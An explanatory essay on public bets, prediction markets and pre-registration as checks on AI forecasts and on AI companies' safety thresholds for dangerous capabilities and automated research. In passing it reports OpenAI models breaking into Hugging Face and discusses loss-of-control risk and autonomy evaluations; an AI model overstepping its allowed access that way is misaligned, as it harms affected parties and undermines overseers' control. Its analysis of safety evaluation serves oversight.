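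Cowen's colleagues had already explained why it is hard to infer people's beliefs from their portfolios. Caplan told him that portfolios are bets on "a narrow range of tightly bundled questions", and Tabarrok told him that there are too few assets to match all the ways the future could go. No share or option pays out only if AI escapes human control. A public bet with written terms comes closer to isolating the belief that it will, provided the bettors can find an event to bet on that would happen before the catastrophe.

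### Few bettors, quick concessions

Public bets on AI are rare, and the same people keep making them. Caplan made four of the bets above. Barnett and Besiroglu made another in 2022, at even odds, against people who expected AI to arrive soon. They would win if at most one of a list of milestones was reached by the end of 2025. The list, given in Manifold's *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*, included the Olympiad gold medal, high scores on several tests and a robot that could unload a dishwasher.

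Barnett conceded in 2023, well before the deadline. He wrote on Manifold that his timelines had been "simply too long", and that he hadn't noticed that he would lose unless progress slowed a lot. Caplan and Litt also revised their views years before their bets were due. All three were better at admitting mistakes than most of Tetlock's experts. But people who volunteer for public bets may be unusually willing to do so, and all three had underestimated AI, so they kept seeing striking evidence that they were wrong. Caplan also gave up only his doubts about how well AI could do on exams, and still scoffs at the idea that it could cause human extinction.

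An offer to bet doesn't guarantee careful thought either. The programmer Victor Taelin said he would stake up to $100,000 on his company having AGI by the end of 2025, which he defined as an algorithm that could prove theorems as well as he could. *2025 in AI predictions* marks this prediction as false. People who expect AI to disappoint have missed too. *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash* describes a bet between two people who both expect gradual progress. One gave about a 25% chance that revenue at leading AI companies would collapse by the end of 2026, and the other about 4%. With weeks left, revenue is far higher than when they made the bet.

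Caplan, in Econlib (2013), explained the shortage of bets by saying that getting wrong people to bet is "like pulling teeth". Some refusals do look evasive, especially from people who announce dates. Others are more reasonable, because working out terms takes hours, as Yudkowsky and Christiano found, and a $100 bet is seldom worth the time. Some people worried about AI say that no bet would convince their critics, and ask whether those who feared nuclear war were hypocrites for not rearranging their finances around it.

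A refusal is therefore most informative when the bet would cost little to accept and the speaker has already named an event and a date, as Musk had in 2024. Someone who says only that AI "could" be catastrophic has given an opponent nothing to bet against, so the opponent must ask her what she expects to see by 2030 before offering a bet.

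## Prediction markets and public forecasting platforms

A prediction market lets people bet on questions about AI without finding an opponent or spending days agreeing on terms. The platform or one of its users writes a question with resolution criteria, and anyone can buy a contract that pays $1 if the answer is yes. If the contract costs 30 cents, a trader who thinks the event is 40% likely expects to gain 10 cents per contract. Her buying pushes the price up, while traders who think the event is less likely bet against her and push it down. People treat the price at which it settles as the probability of the event.

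Forecasting platforms such as Metaculus ask each forecaster for a probability and publish the median, giving more weight to recent forecasts. This median can be very different from a market price. Suppose two people with $100 each think an event is 10% likely, and a third with $800 thinks it is 60% likely. The median is 10%. If all three bet to maximize the long-run growth of their money, the price of a contract that pays $1 if the event happens settles at the average of their beliefs weighted by their money, which is 50 cents. Weighting by money improves the forecast if the third person got rich by being right about similar questions, but not if she inherited the money.

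| Platform | What people stake | Who decides the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus | Nothing, though accuracy earns points and sometimes prizes | Site staff or named judges |
| Manifold | Play money | Usually the person who wrote the question |
| Polymarket | A cryptocurrency worth about $1 a unit | Anyone who posts a bond, then token holders if others object |
| Kalshi | US dollars | Kalshi |

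Kalshi is the most conventional of the four. A US regulator approved it in 2020. Built In's *What Is Kalshi?* puts its value at $22 billion and its users at about 5.1 million. According to Kalshi's *Market Outcomes*, the company itself determines each contract's outcome by applying the contract's written rules to data from a source the contract specifies.

Polymarket lets its users decide how a market resolves. Anyone can propose an outcome by posting a bond, typically $750, and the market settles if nobody objects within two hours. If people challenge two proposals in a row, holders of a cryptocurrency called UMA vote on the answer. Polymarket may publish a clarification after trading has begun, but the clarification can't change the question's "fundamental intent", which traders can disagree about.

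### Four tests for a "weakly general" AI

The best-known AI question on Metaculus has been open since January 2020. It asks when someone will publicly announce the first "weakly general" AI system. Metaculus' *Date Weakly General AI is Publicly Known* (2020) gives four criteria, all of which its author thought a typical college-educated person could easily meet:

- Reliably pass a Turing test, in which judges chat with a program and a person and try to tell them apart, of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize.
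- Score at least 90% on a hard version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, which tests whether a reader can tell what a pronoun refers to.
- Reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, a US college admissions exam, using only images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data.
- Learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen alone, and explore all 24 rooms after less than 100 hours of play.

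A single system has to do all four, and it must be unified enough to explain its exam answers or describe the game as it plays, so developers can't just combine four specialised programs. The question resolves when someone demonstrates such a system, or when its developers make a "confident credible statement" that it qualifies. If people disagree, the question's author and two AI experts he chooses vote on it.

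These criteria are far more specific than most public claims about AI, but they rely partly on the Loebner Prize, which held its last contest in 2019, before the question opened. That year, members of the public replaced the panel of judges. A separate Metaculus question, *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal for an AI* (2021), opened after the prize had ended. Five people answered it, with a median of July 2031, and Metaculus resolved it as "ambiguous" in March 2025. The weakly general question is still answerable because it requires only a test "of the type" that would win the prize, but somebody would have to recreate the contest.

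*On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* describes what that would involve. In the 2018 format, each of four judges questioned every program alongside a person for 25 minutes, and a program had to fool half the judges to win silver. The post argues that this is the hardest of the four criteria, because judges can direct their questions at any weakness they find. It also points out that even a program nobody could tell from a human would sometimes lose by chance. If the judges could only guess, each would be wrong half the time, so the program would have an 11/16 (69%) chance of fooling at least two of the four and would fail nearly a third of the time. The word "reliably" doesn't specify how many contests a program must win.

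The SAT criterion has become hard to check for a different reason. AI companies now train their models on much of the public internet, which contains many old exams. A leading model may well have been trained on more than ten of them, and outsiders usually can't inspect the training data.

### Is the ability missing, or only the test?

Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, argued in February 2026 that AI had met all the criteria except the Atari game. Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026) reports that he credited GPT-4.5 with the Turing test, GPT-3 with the Winograd challenge and GPT-4 with the SAT. But the question requires a single model to do all of these. GPT-4.5 also passed a Turing test with five-minute conversations rather than 25-minute ones. OpenAI's papers report that GPT-3 scored about 78% on Winogrande, the hard version that the question suggests,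 and that GPT-4 scored 87.5%. Later models are much more capable, so a single current model could probably meet the Winograd and SAT score requirements, but Mollick's examples don't show that any system has met the written criteria.

*Montezuma's Revenge* was difficult for older systems because a player has to do many things correctly before earning any points. The blog post *Pushing Operator to the Limit with Video Games* called the question "resolved in spirit" after the post's author tested Operator, an early OpenAI agent that used a computer. Operator struggled with the real game, so the author built a simpler one with a ladder and a grappling hook. Operator worked out the hook but got stuck on the ladder until the author explained that it was moving. This is weak evidence that the criterion had been met, since the agent failed the prescribed test and needed help with an easier one.

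The evidence from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is much stronger. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar games whose rules the player has to discover. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 62.7% when the model could carry forward only its own notes, and 99.9% with software that also preserved its earlier reasoning. Astra needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra model autonomously completes Portal in 24 hours* reports that Astra also finished the puzzle game *Portal* by itself in that time. A model could have read guides to *Portal* or *Montezuma's Revenge* during training, so people could dispute whether it had learned the game by playing. This is less of a concern for ARC-AGI-3 because not all of the tested games were public.

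The question is therefore probably still open mainly because nobody has run the tests in the prescribed form. The Turing test leaves the most doubt, because a judge can expose many commercial models by asking for something their makers have trained them to refuse, or for a fact that no ordinary person would know. A company could train a model to hide these signs, but it has little commercial reason to build a product that passes for human to win an obsolete prize.

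### A date that moved the wrong way

| When | Median date for "weakly general" AI | Median date for "general" AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 2 May 2027 (July) | 4 April 2030 (February) |
| June 2026 | 23 June 2028 | February 2033 |
| October 2026 | 3 September 2027 | 8 November 2030 |

The 2025 figures come from two Metaculus questions, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) and *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020). The second has harder criteria, including a robot that can assemble a complicated model car.

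By June 2026, Metaculus forecasters had pushed back their date for weakly general AI by almost 14 months, although Todd found that AI had advanced faster than nearly everyone predicted over most of that period. Forecasters may have come to expect a long wait for somebody to run the tests or for the judges to accept the result, or the group of people answering may have changed. A reader who took the later date as evidence that AI was slowing down would have been mistaken.

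After Astra's release in September the median moved earlier again, and by late October it was about ten months away. Metaculus forecasters then gave a 25% chance to a date before 23 September 2026, which had already passed. The rules allow for this because they use the date when someone first described the system, even if the judges accept it later. Some of that probability may come from people who hadn't updated their forecasts. The rest implies that a qualifying system may already exist, so forecasters are partly predicting whether the judges will accept it.

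When a user opened Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, the Metaculus median was 18 October 2025, a date that has now passed. One trader bet against it because the written criteria included the Atari game and required a single system. Someone betting on the general idea of weakly general AI, rather than on those criteria, could reasonably have taken the other side.

### Criteria that are too easy or too personal

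Metaculus's harder question may have the opposite fault, because a system could pass every listed test and still be unable to do much of what people associate with AGI. Traders can bet on this in Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, which resolves as yes if the market's author would find it "absurd" to call the system that settles the Metaculus question AGI. As a rough guide, the author asks whether the system has any fundamental limitation that would stop it running a company, developing medicines or fighting a war.

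The market's price was 76%, but only seven people had traded on it, using 77 units of play money. They were predicting how one person, the market's author, would feel about a future machine. If he is unsure, he may settle the market at a probability based on a poll of AI safety researchers he likes. This market captures something that the Metaculus criteria may miss, but people who disagree with its author needn't accept his verdict.

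Manifold's *Will pre-2026 AI out-forecast the Metaculus community?* explicitly relied on one person's judgment. If no result settled the question by the end of 2025, the market would resolve to its author's "subjective credence" that an existing AI could out-forecast the community. The price would then reflect traders' guesses about the author's credence. The author later specified that one engineer could spend four months adapting the system, and promised not to trade. One commenter put the chance at 90% when the price was about 46%, but if he expected the author to settle on 60%, a contract was worth only 60 cents to him, whatever he believed about AI.

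This fallback has an advantage over the Loebner criterion because it guarantees an answer even if nobody runs the experiment. A panel chosen in advance would keep that advantage and depend less on one person. For example, a committee of the author and two experts can settle Manifold's copy of the harder Metaculus question by majority vote, even if nobody has demonstrated a qualifying system. The equivalent panel for the weakly general question votes only when someone disputes a claim that a system qualifies.

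### Why a ten-year price can stay wrong

Clear criteria don't guarantee an accurate price if traders have to wait a long time for their money. Suppose traders can bet on whether AI will cause some disaster within ten years, and one trader is certain that it won't. If the yes contract costs 20 cents, she can bet against it for 80 cents and collect $1 in ten years. But 80 cents in a bank at 4% interest would grow to about $1.18, so she earns more by leaving her money there.

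At 4% annual interest, a dollar received in ten years is worth 1/1.04¹⁰ today, or about 68 cents. Betting against the event costs $1 minus the price of a yes contract, so a trader gains only if that price is above about 32 cents. A price of 30 cents could therefore go uncorrected even if every well-informed trader thought the event impossible. The 32-cent threshold falls as the deadline approaches, so betting against a 30-cent price would become profitable after about a year. With five years left, a price of 17 cents could still go uncorrected.

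The gap is just as wide for less extreme beliefs. With ten years to go, someone who gives the event a 10% chance should pay at most 10% of 68 cents, or about 7 cents, for a yes contract. A no contract is worth 90% of 68 cents to her, or about 61 cents, and it costs less than that only when the yes price is above 39 cents. Between 7 and 39 cents she has no financial reason to trade, so her opinion has no effect on the price.

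Platforms can reduce this problem by paying interest on open bets. Kalshi pays eligible US users 3.5% a year if they keep at least $250 with it. If a trader could earn 4% elsewhere, a ten-year bet has to make up only half a percentage point a year, so a sceptic who is certain the event won't happen would bet against any price above about 5 cents. Polymarket has paid 4% on certain markets, with the stated aim of keeping long-term prices accurate. If that rate were guaranteed, the threshold would fall to zero. However, neither company guarantees its rate for ten years, and traders also have to trust that the platform will survive.

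Traders who bet on human extinction can't collect if they win, so paying interest on their stakes doesn't help. In Caplan's end-of-the-world bets, the optimist paid first, but a standard market contract doesn't allow this. A contract that pays out on extinction is therefore worthless to its holder even if she is sure extinction will happen, and a low price gives no information about the risk.

Unpaid forecasts have a similar flaw. Metaculus shows a 1% chance that humans will be extinct five years after AGI. Forecasters can receive a score only if people survive, so a forecaster who cares about her score does best by answering as close to zero as the site allows. Forecasters may still believe the 1%, but the scoring gives them no reason to work out whether 1% or 10% is nearer the truth.

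### When a good law looks dangerous

Governments would learn more from a market that showed what a policy would do. In a conditional market, traders might bet on whether an AI disaster will happen if Congress passes a moratorium on training large models, and get their money back if Congress doesn't pass one. In a second market, they bet on whether a disaster will happen if there is no moratorium. The difference between the two prices seems to show the moratorium's effect.

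Suppose alarming incidents occur in one in five possible futures, and Congress passes the moratorium in 80% of those but only 5% of the others. After alarming incidents, the chance of a disaster is 30% without the moratorium and 20% with it. In the other futures, the chance is 3% without the moratorium and 2% with it. The market that assumes a moratorium would price a disaster at about 16 cents and the other market at about 4 cents, so someone who read the gap as the moratorium's effect would conclude that it quadruples the risk. In fact, the moratorium cuts the risk by a third whether or not there are alarming incidents, but its market price is higher because Congress usually passes it when the danger is already high.

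Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, makes the same point about elections, since voters may choose a party because the economy is already in trouble. Traders can't bet on the effect directly, because only one of the two futures happens. He also explains that platforms run few conditional markets of any kind because they have to refund everyone when the condition fails, and because such questions attract fewer customers than sports betting.

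AI forecasters can answer conditional questions without customers or refunds, and Alexander reports that they now match or beat the best people on ordinary questions. About a year earlier, however, the Forecasting Research Institute found that they did significantly worse on conditional ones. The institute is now testing them on *Freeciv*, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and compare the outcomes. AI forecasters may still do worse at predicting the effects of real laws, because far more can happen in the real world than in a game.

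### What attracts traders, and who knows the answer

People who forecast for free seem more interested in AI's abilities than in its dangers. In late October, about 1,800 people had answered Metaculus's question on weakly general AI, and 755 had forecast the best score on ARC-AGI-2, a reasoning test, before 2027. Only 168 had answered the question about extinction five years after AGI. On Manifold, the market behind the site's AGI countdown clock, *AGI When?*, had about 1,100 traders and a trading volume of 1.1 million in play money.

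Traders betting real money have another reason to prefer questions that resolve soon. A bet on next month's leaderboard, a model's release date or a company's stock market listing returns their stake quickly, while a bet on a disaster by 2035 may tie it up for years. Platforms have also been opening many more short-term questions. *Insider Risks in Polymarket Political Markets* (2026), by the anti-corruption research group ACDC, reports that the number of business markets opened on Polymarket grew about 25-fold in 2025 and science markets 58-fold, compared with just over twofold for politics. These categories include much besides AI, and the counts don't measure trading volume.

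Short-term markets on AI companies also have many potential insiders. An employee may know a release date weeks before the public does. In late 2025, journalists reported on a pseudonymous Polymarket account that had won about $1 million betting on Google's list of the year's top searches, after earlier profits from bets on the release date of Google's Gemini 3 model. These wins made people suspect an insider, but they don't prove it. Wired reported in February 2026 that OpenAI had dismissed an employee for using confidential information on prediction markets.

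Insider trading can make a market's price more accurate, since the insider's bets reveal part of what she knows. But it takes money from other traders, and outsiders who expect to lose will stop trading. Staff may also be able to change the outcome they bet on, for instance by delaying a release. An employee who knows that a model failed a safety test could in principle warn the public by moving a market's price, but only if a market on that danger exists and pays out soon enough to be worth the risk to her job.

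Precise rules can also produce arbitrary results. Polymarket's monthly markets on which company has the best AI model have used a public leaderboard based on users' votes. In 2025 their rules broke ties by alphabetical order, so Google would have beaten xAI if their models had tied. UMA voters settle Polymarket's disputed markets, including those about AI. In the best-known recent dispute, in March 2025, they ruled that Ukraine had agreed to a minerals deal with the United States, although the two countries had not yet signed one. Polymarket acknowledged that the result was unexpected but refused refunds.

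### Do public speakers pay attention?

News organisations frequently cite Kalshi's prices, according to Built In, and some people who write about AI cite Metaculus. Mollick used Metaculus's criteria to argue that AI had nearly reached a milestone. Narayanan and Kapoor quoted one of its forecasts to argue that such milestones mean little for policy. Metaculus gave these writers something definite to discuss, but they didn't have to change their minds.

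Company leaders have been able to ignore the criteria. On 6 September 2026, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, posted "AGI has arrived" in response to Astra. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* reports that Gary Marcus replied within hours that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". Forrester also criticises Marcus for helping to write a definition of AGI and then switching to ten harder requirements from a bet. Those requirements are specific, though, and if they are the ten tasks in his bet with Miles Brundage, he chose them long before Astra existed.

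*OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, by Siegler, recounts that at Astra's launch OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" but said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". No test could refute that claim, because it is about what is reasonable to feel. OpenAI could have made a more precise claim, since Metaculus accepts a confident and credible statement from a developer as grounds for resolving its AGI question. The question was still open seven weeks later, so either OpenAI had made no such statement or the judges had not accepted one.

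Speakers also have good reason not to defer to these forecasts automatically. Alexander says that in the summer of 2026, leading human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem that year. A commentator who dropped a bold prediction because of that figure would have regretted it within months. Todd changed his public position this year after comparing forecasts with results, not because a market price had moved.

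## Tests and safety thresholds fixed in advance

Nobody seems to have run Metaculus's tests for weakly general AI, but AI companies test their own models, including for dangerous abilities. They usually choose the tests themselves and decide what the results mean. Medical researchers had similar freedom until journals and governments began to require pre-registration, which means publishing a test, its pass mark and the planned analysis before anyone knows the results.

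Pre-registration seems to have made a large difference in medicine. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin (2015) compared 55 large, publicly funded American trials of ways to prevent or treat heart disease. Of the 30 published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit on their main outcome, compared with two of the 25 published later, when researchers had to register that outcome in advance. Other things changed over those years, so registration may not explain the whole drop.

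### What has to be settled beforehand

A test binds the person who runs it only if they fix five things in advance: the task, the effort put into drawing out the model's ability, the pass mark, the analysis and the consequence of the result. That effort, which researchers call "elicitation", covers how many attempts the model gets, what tools it has and how skilfully people instruct it.

Suppose a company promises to withhold a model if it can break into at least half of 20 practice computer networks. The model has a 10% chance of breaking into a given network on each attempt. With one attempt per network, it will break into about two of them, and the company can call it safe. With ten attempts per network, its chance on each rises to 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%, so it will break into about 13 and fail the safety test. The company could honestly report either result because its promise didn't specify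 the number of attempts. The higher figure is more relevant because an attacker could also try ten times.

Even if the company fixes the number of attempts at ten, it can still choose how to interpret the results. If it hasn't fixed the task list, it can decide that seven of the 13 networks where the model succeeded had unrealistically old software and exclude them, leaving six successes on the remaining 13 networks, or 46%. If it hasn't fixed the analysis, it can report the average success per attempt, which is 10%. If the pass mark was only "a substantial share", it can decide that 65% isn't substantial. If it never specified what would follow a failure, it can accept that the model failed and announce "appropriate measures". Each of these choices may be defensible, but a company that makes them after seeing the results knows which one will let it release the model.

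### Programmers who expected AI to save time

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) shows how much people can learn from predictions recorded beforehand. For this trial, METR recruited 16 programmers who had worked on large open-source projects for an average of five years. The programmers supplied 246 real jobs, such as fixing bugs, which took about two hours on average. They estimated how long each job would take with and without AI tools, and a simulated coin toss then decided whether they could use AI on it.

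The programmers predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%. Economists and machine-learning experts, whose payments depended on their accuracy, predicted cuts of 39% and 38%. Jobs took 19% longer when the programmers could use AI. Afterwards, the programmers still believed it had cut their time by 20%.

They predicted reasonably well which jobs would take long, with a correlation of about 0.6 between predicted and actual times, but they were wrong about how much AI would help them. If they hadn't recorded their forecasts beforehand, many of them might have remembered being doubtful from the start.

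The size of the slowdown also depended on the method of analysis. A plain comparison of average times gave 34%. The jobs on which programmers could use AI happened to be slightly harder, so Becker and colleagues corrected for this with the programmers' own estimates and reported 19%. Other methods gave similar slowdowns. In the paper's main text, Becker and colleagues don't mention an analysis plan published beforehand. Such a plan would have shown that they chose the correction before seeing how it changed the result.

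The trial tested early-2025 tools on projects that the programmers knew extremely well, and METR warned against applying the result to other settings or later models. In August 2025, METR began a larger trial with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reported that AI reduced task time by 18% for the returning programmers and by 4% for the new ones, but both margins of error included zero.

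METR considers even these figures unreliable, because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% said they had kept some jobs out of the trial to avoid doing them by hand, and one completed none of the jobs for which AI was forbidden. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. For example, if a programmer's jobs would all take equally long without AI, and AI halves the time needed for a third of them but doesn't affect the rest, it saves her about 17% of her time. If she withholds the third that AI helps with, the trial will find no effect.

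In a progress report the same month, METR (2026) concluded that recent models speed programmers up meaningfully, but that this kind of trial can no longer measure by how much. Pre-registration would have allowed this conclusion, since it requires researchers to report the planned result along with their reasons for distrusting it, as METR did here.

### Few registered tests of danger

Researchers have registered very few tests of dangerous abilities in advance. One exception is *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), a trial with 153 participants who had little laboratory experience. Shen Zhou Hong and colleagues gave a randomly chosen group access to language models and limited the rest to the internet. All participants then attempted laboratory tasks that together resemble the work of producing a virus.

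The main measure was whether people completed the core sequence of tasks. About 5% of those with AI did, compared with nearly 7% of those without. On the task of growing cells, 69% of the AI group succeeded and 55% of the others, a difference just short of statistical significance. If the researchers had been free to pick the main measure afterwards, they could have chosen the cell result to suggest that AI adds risk, or the full sequence to suggest that it doesn't. Registering the measure in advance prevented this. But only about nine people completed the sequence, too few to rule out a fairly large effect in either direction.

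It is hard to find a test of misalignment (a model's tendency to pursue goals its makers didn't intend) for which the testers registered a pass mark in advance. One good reason is that researchers often discover bad behaviour by exploring, before they know what to look for. Another is that published test questions can end up in the next model's training data. Publishing a detailed biological test could also help people who want to cause harm.

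A company could pre-register a test plan and still keep it secret by publishing a cryptographic fingerprint of it, a short code that would change if anyone altered a word of the plan. After the test, the company could show the plan to a trusted outsider, who would check it against the code. This would take almost no money or effort, so although the danger of leaks explains why companies keep their plans secret, it doesn't explain why nobody can tell whether the plans changed.

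### Thresholds as conditional promises

Companies' safety frameworks come closest to pre-registration in form. In a framework, a company promises to add safeguards or stop if a model reaches a specified level of ability, called a capability threshold. Anthropic published the first of these, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, and OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework three months later.

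Anthropic said at the time that its policy would require it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety measures fell behind. But it could also imagine "a substantial loosening of these restrictions" in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that it risked catastrophe. The October 2024 version extended this exception to competitors. Anthropic wrote that "we might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if another developer passed a threshold without equivalent protection and its actions posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic itself would judge whether these conditions had been met.

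OpenAI made a similar change. Under its 2023 framework, it could release only models whose risk it rated "medium" or lower after adding safeguards. In April 2025 it replaced this with a rule that allowed it to release "high" capability models with sufficient safeguards. It added that if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable protection, "we may adjust our requirements". OpenAI promised to announce any adjustment publicly and to keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

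The thresholds also contain loose terms. In OpenAI's 2025 framework, one way for a model to reach the "critical" level in cybersecurity is to find and exploit unknown flaws "in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention". People could reasonably disagree about how many systems count as "many" and how well defended a "hardened" one has to be. The threshold for AI research is more exact in parts. OpenAI would count AI's research ability as critical if AI produced a new generation of models in a fifth of the time that similar progress took in 2024, and kept this up for several months.

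### When a threshold is hard to test

The companies' main defence is that they wrote the early thresholds when they knew little about what future models could do or how to measure it. Anthropic's threshold for AI research supports this. In 2023, a model would reach the pass mark in Anthropic's tests for dangerous autonomy by completing half of a set of tasks at least one time in ten. In October 2024, Anthropic adopted the threshold of a model that could "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Researcher at Anthropic", which described the danger better but was much harder to test.

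By February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 did so well on most of the automated tests that these could no longer rule out its having reached the threshold. Anthropic's argument relied partly on a survey of how its own staff used the model. METR (2026) reviewed the argument in May and objected that the survey was small, framed its questions badly and offered too few possible answers. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR said it would probably have rejected the conclusion if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence. It still agreed that the risk was very low, based on its own tests and the lack of reports of the model automating any key field.

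Uncertainty can make a company more careful if its safety rule requires it to show that a model is below a threshold. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it hadn't established that the model could give dangerous help with biological weapons, but it couldn't rule this out, so it applied stronger safeguards. OpenAI did the same two months later with ChatGPT agent, a model that can use a computer. If the rule had instead required proof of danger, both companies could have released the same models without the extra safeguards.

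The date of a revision also matters. Eight days before releasing Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed the security standard the model had to meet, so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. Protecting a model from skilled, determined employees is very difficult, and the old wording may have been unrealistic. But an outsider can't tell whether Anthropic changed the standard because it was wrong or because the company was about to miss it. The same revision made a year earlier would have raised less suspicion.

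Anthropic made a much larger change in February 2026 with version 3 of its policy. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode complained that the new version "abandons unilateral commitments to slow or stop" when the company can't give enough assurance about risk. He also criticised Anthropic for writing a second, weaker document to comply with laws such as SB 53. This "frontier compliance framework" has no binding rules for models used only inside the company. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that Dario Amodei defended both changes as necessary for flexibility and listed sacrifices Anthropic had made for safety, including delaying its Mythos model.

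Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gave another reason in February, when he told *Time* magazine that it wouldn't help anyone if Anthropic stopped training models while its competitors carried on. This is a serious argument against a company stopping by itself, but it has little to do with poor knowledge. Competition was just as foreseeable in 2023, when Anthropic used the promise to show that it was unusually responsible.

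A company has good reason to revise a threshold it set when it knew little, provided that readers can see what the revision changed. For at least one round of tests after the revision, it could report its models' results against both the old threshold and the new one. If a model crosses only the old one, the company would then have to explain why crossing it no longer matters.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) says she thinks companies' claims about the risk of losing control of AI are "far too high-level and imprecise" for anyone to verify or disprove, and that there are no settled methods for measuring this risk. She therefore wants companies and outside investigators to produce far more concrete evidence before people concentrate on auditing. She also mentions that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing some training to improve safety after the incidents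 of 2026, so companies sometimes act without having reached a pre-set threshold. But her proposal gives outsiders a reason to ask for registered tests now, because investigators who turn a vague worry into a definite hypothesis can write down what would refute it before they look.

### Has AI doubled the pace at Anthropic?

Anthropic's threshold for AI research was soon a difficult test of these ideas. The 2024 policy had defined a dramatic acceleration as two years of progress, at the average pace of 2018 to 2024, in a single year. Anthropic had updated its threshold for automated AI research since February, according to the table of contents of its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August. The factor of 2 was still central to its assessment.

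In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) contrasts this with the private version that METR read. In that version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2. It thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

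Anthropic's public sentence was a precise, checkable claim, and it was true on Anthropic's own central estimate. It was misleading because it left out how close and how uncertain that estimate was. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

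METR published its own measurements on the same day, 5 November, in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Its staff had spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewing about fifteen employees and examining internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main figures. Since October 2025, Anthropic's index of its models' abilities had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures between 1.1 and 2.9. Including other companies' models lowered the estimate to 1.4.

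It's unclear from these figures whether the pace has doubled, because 2 is well inside the interval. The threshold has been crossed if it's enough that the company can no longer rule out 2, but not if the central estimate has to reach 2. Anthropic would also have to specify the baseline. METR compared recent progress with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, while the 2024 policy used an earlier period, and the pace may have doubled relative to one period but not the other.

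The cause of the acceleration matters too. METR roughly guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of it. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR was confident that faster growth in computing power didn't explain the acceleration, but that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. If a threshold covers only acceleration caused by AI, and AI accounts for 80% of a 90% increase, the relevant factor is about 1.7 instead of 1.9, assuming the causes simply add up. Whether other causes count is therefore another unwritten rule that could decide the result.

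### Astra's restricted release

A threshold seems to have had an effect when OpenAI rated Astra critical for cybersecurity and at first limited the model's most powerful abilities to trusted testers. OpenAI presumably lost some sales by restricting a flagship product in a very competitive market.

OpenAI's 2025 framework had a stricter rule for models at the critical level, requiring the company to "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards good enough for that level. OpenAI could satisfy this rule by writing a safeguards standard before the release, and it would judge for itself whether the standard was good enough. The threshold may not have caused the restriction either. OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face in July, so releasing a model much better at hacking to everyone in September would have been hard to defend even without a framework.

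Published test results can also change after a launch. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies of OpenAI's announcement of the 3 September launch for Fortune and found that several figures had changed within hours. OpenAI was still changing some of them the next day.

| Result in OpenAI's announcement | First version | Later that day | When Fortune reported |
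|---|---|---|---|
| Astra's rate of false statements | 4.2% | 2% | 4.2% |
| Same rate for OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.2% | 9.4% | 12.2% |
| Mathematics score of Anthropic's Fable 5.1 | 87.8% | 78% | 83% |
| Cybersecurity score of GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.5% | 11.5% | 11.5%, under review |

The changes didn't all favour OpenAI. Two Anthropic models' scores on a health test went up, and the increase in Sol's cybersecurity score made Astra's improvement look smaller. OpenAI told Fortune that most results vary by a few percentage points depending on the model version, the tools and the run, and that it had made corrections so that users could compare models fairly. A benchmark specialist at another company said that such late changes were common, but wanted companies to state what had changed in the test.

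These were mostly figures for customers, and Forlini doesn't report that OpenAI changed the result behind the critical rating. But the cybersecurity score shows that whether a model crosses a threshold can depend on the reasoning setting. Sol scored 11.5% at a level of reasoning that customers couldn't buy, and 5.5% otherwise. If the threshold were 10%, Sol would be above it in one setting and below it in the other. A note in OpenAI's announcement said that scores were "the maximum at any effort". Reporting the maximum is sensible in a danger test, because someone who stole the model could use any setting, but it overstates the performance available to customers.

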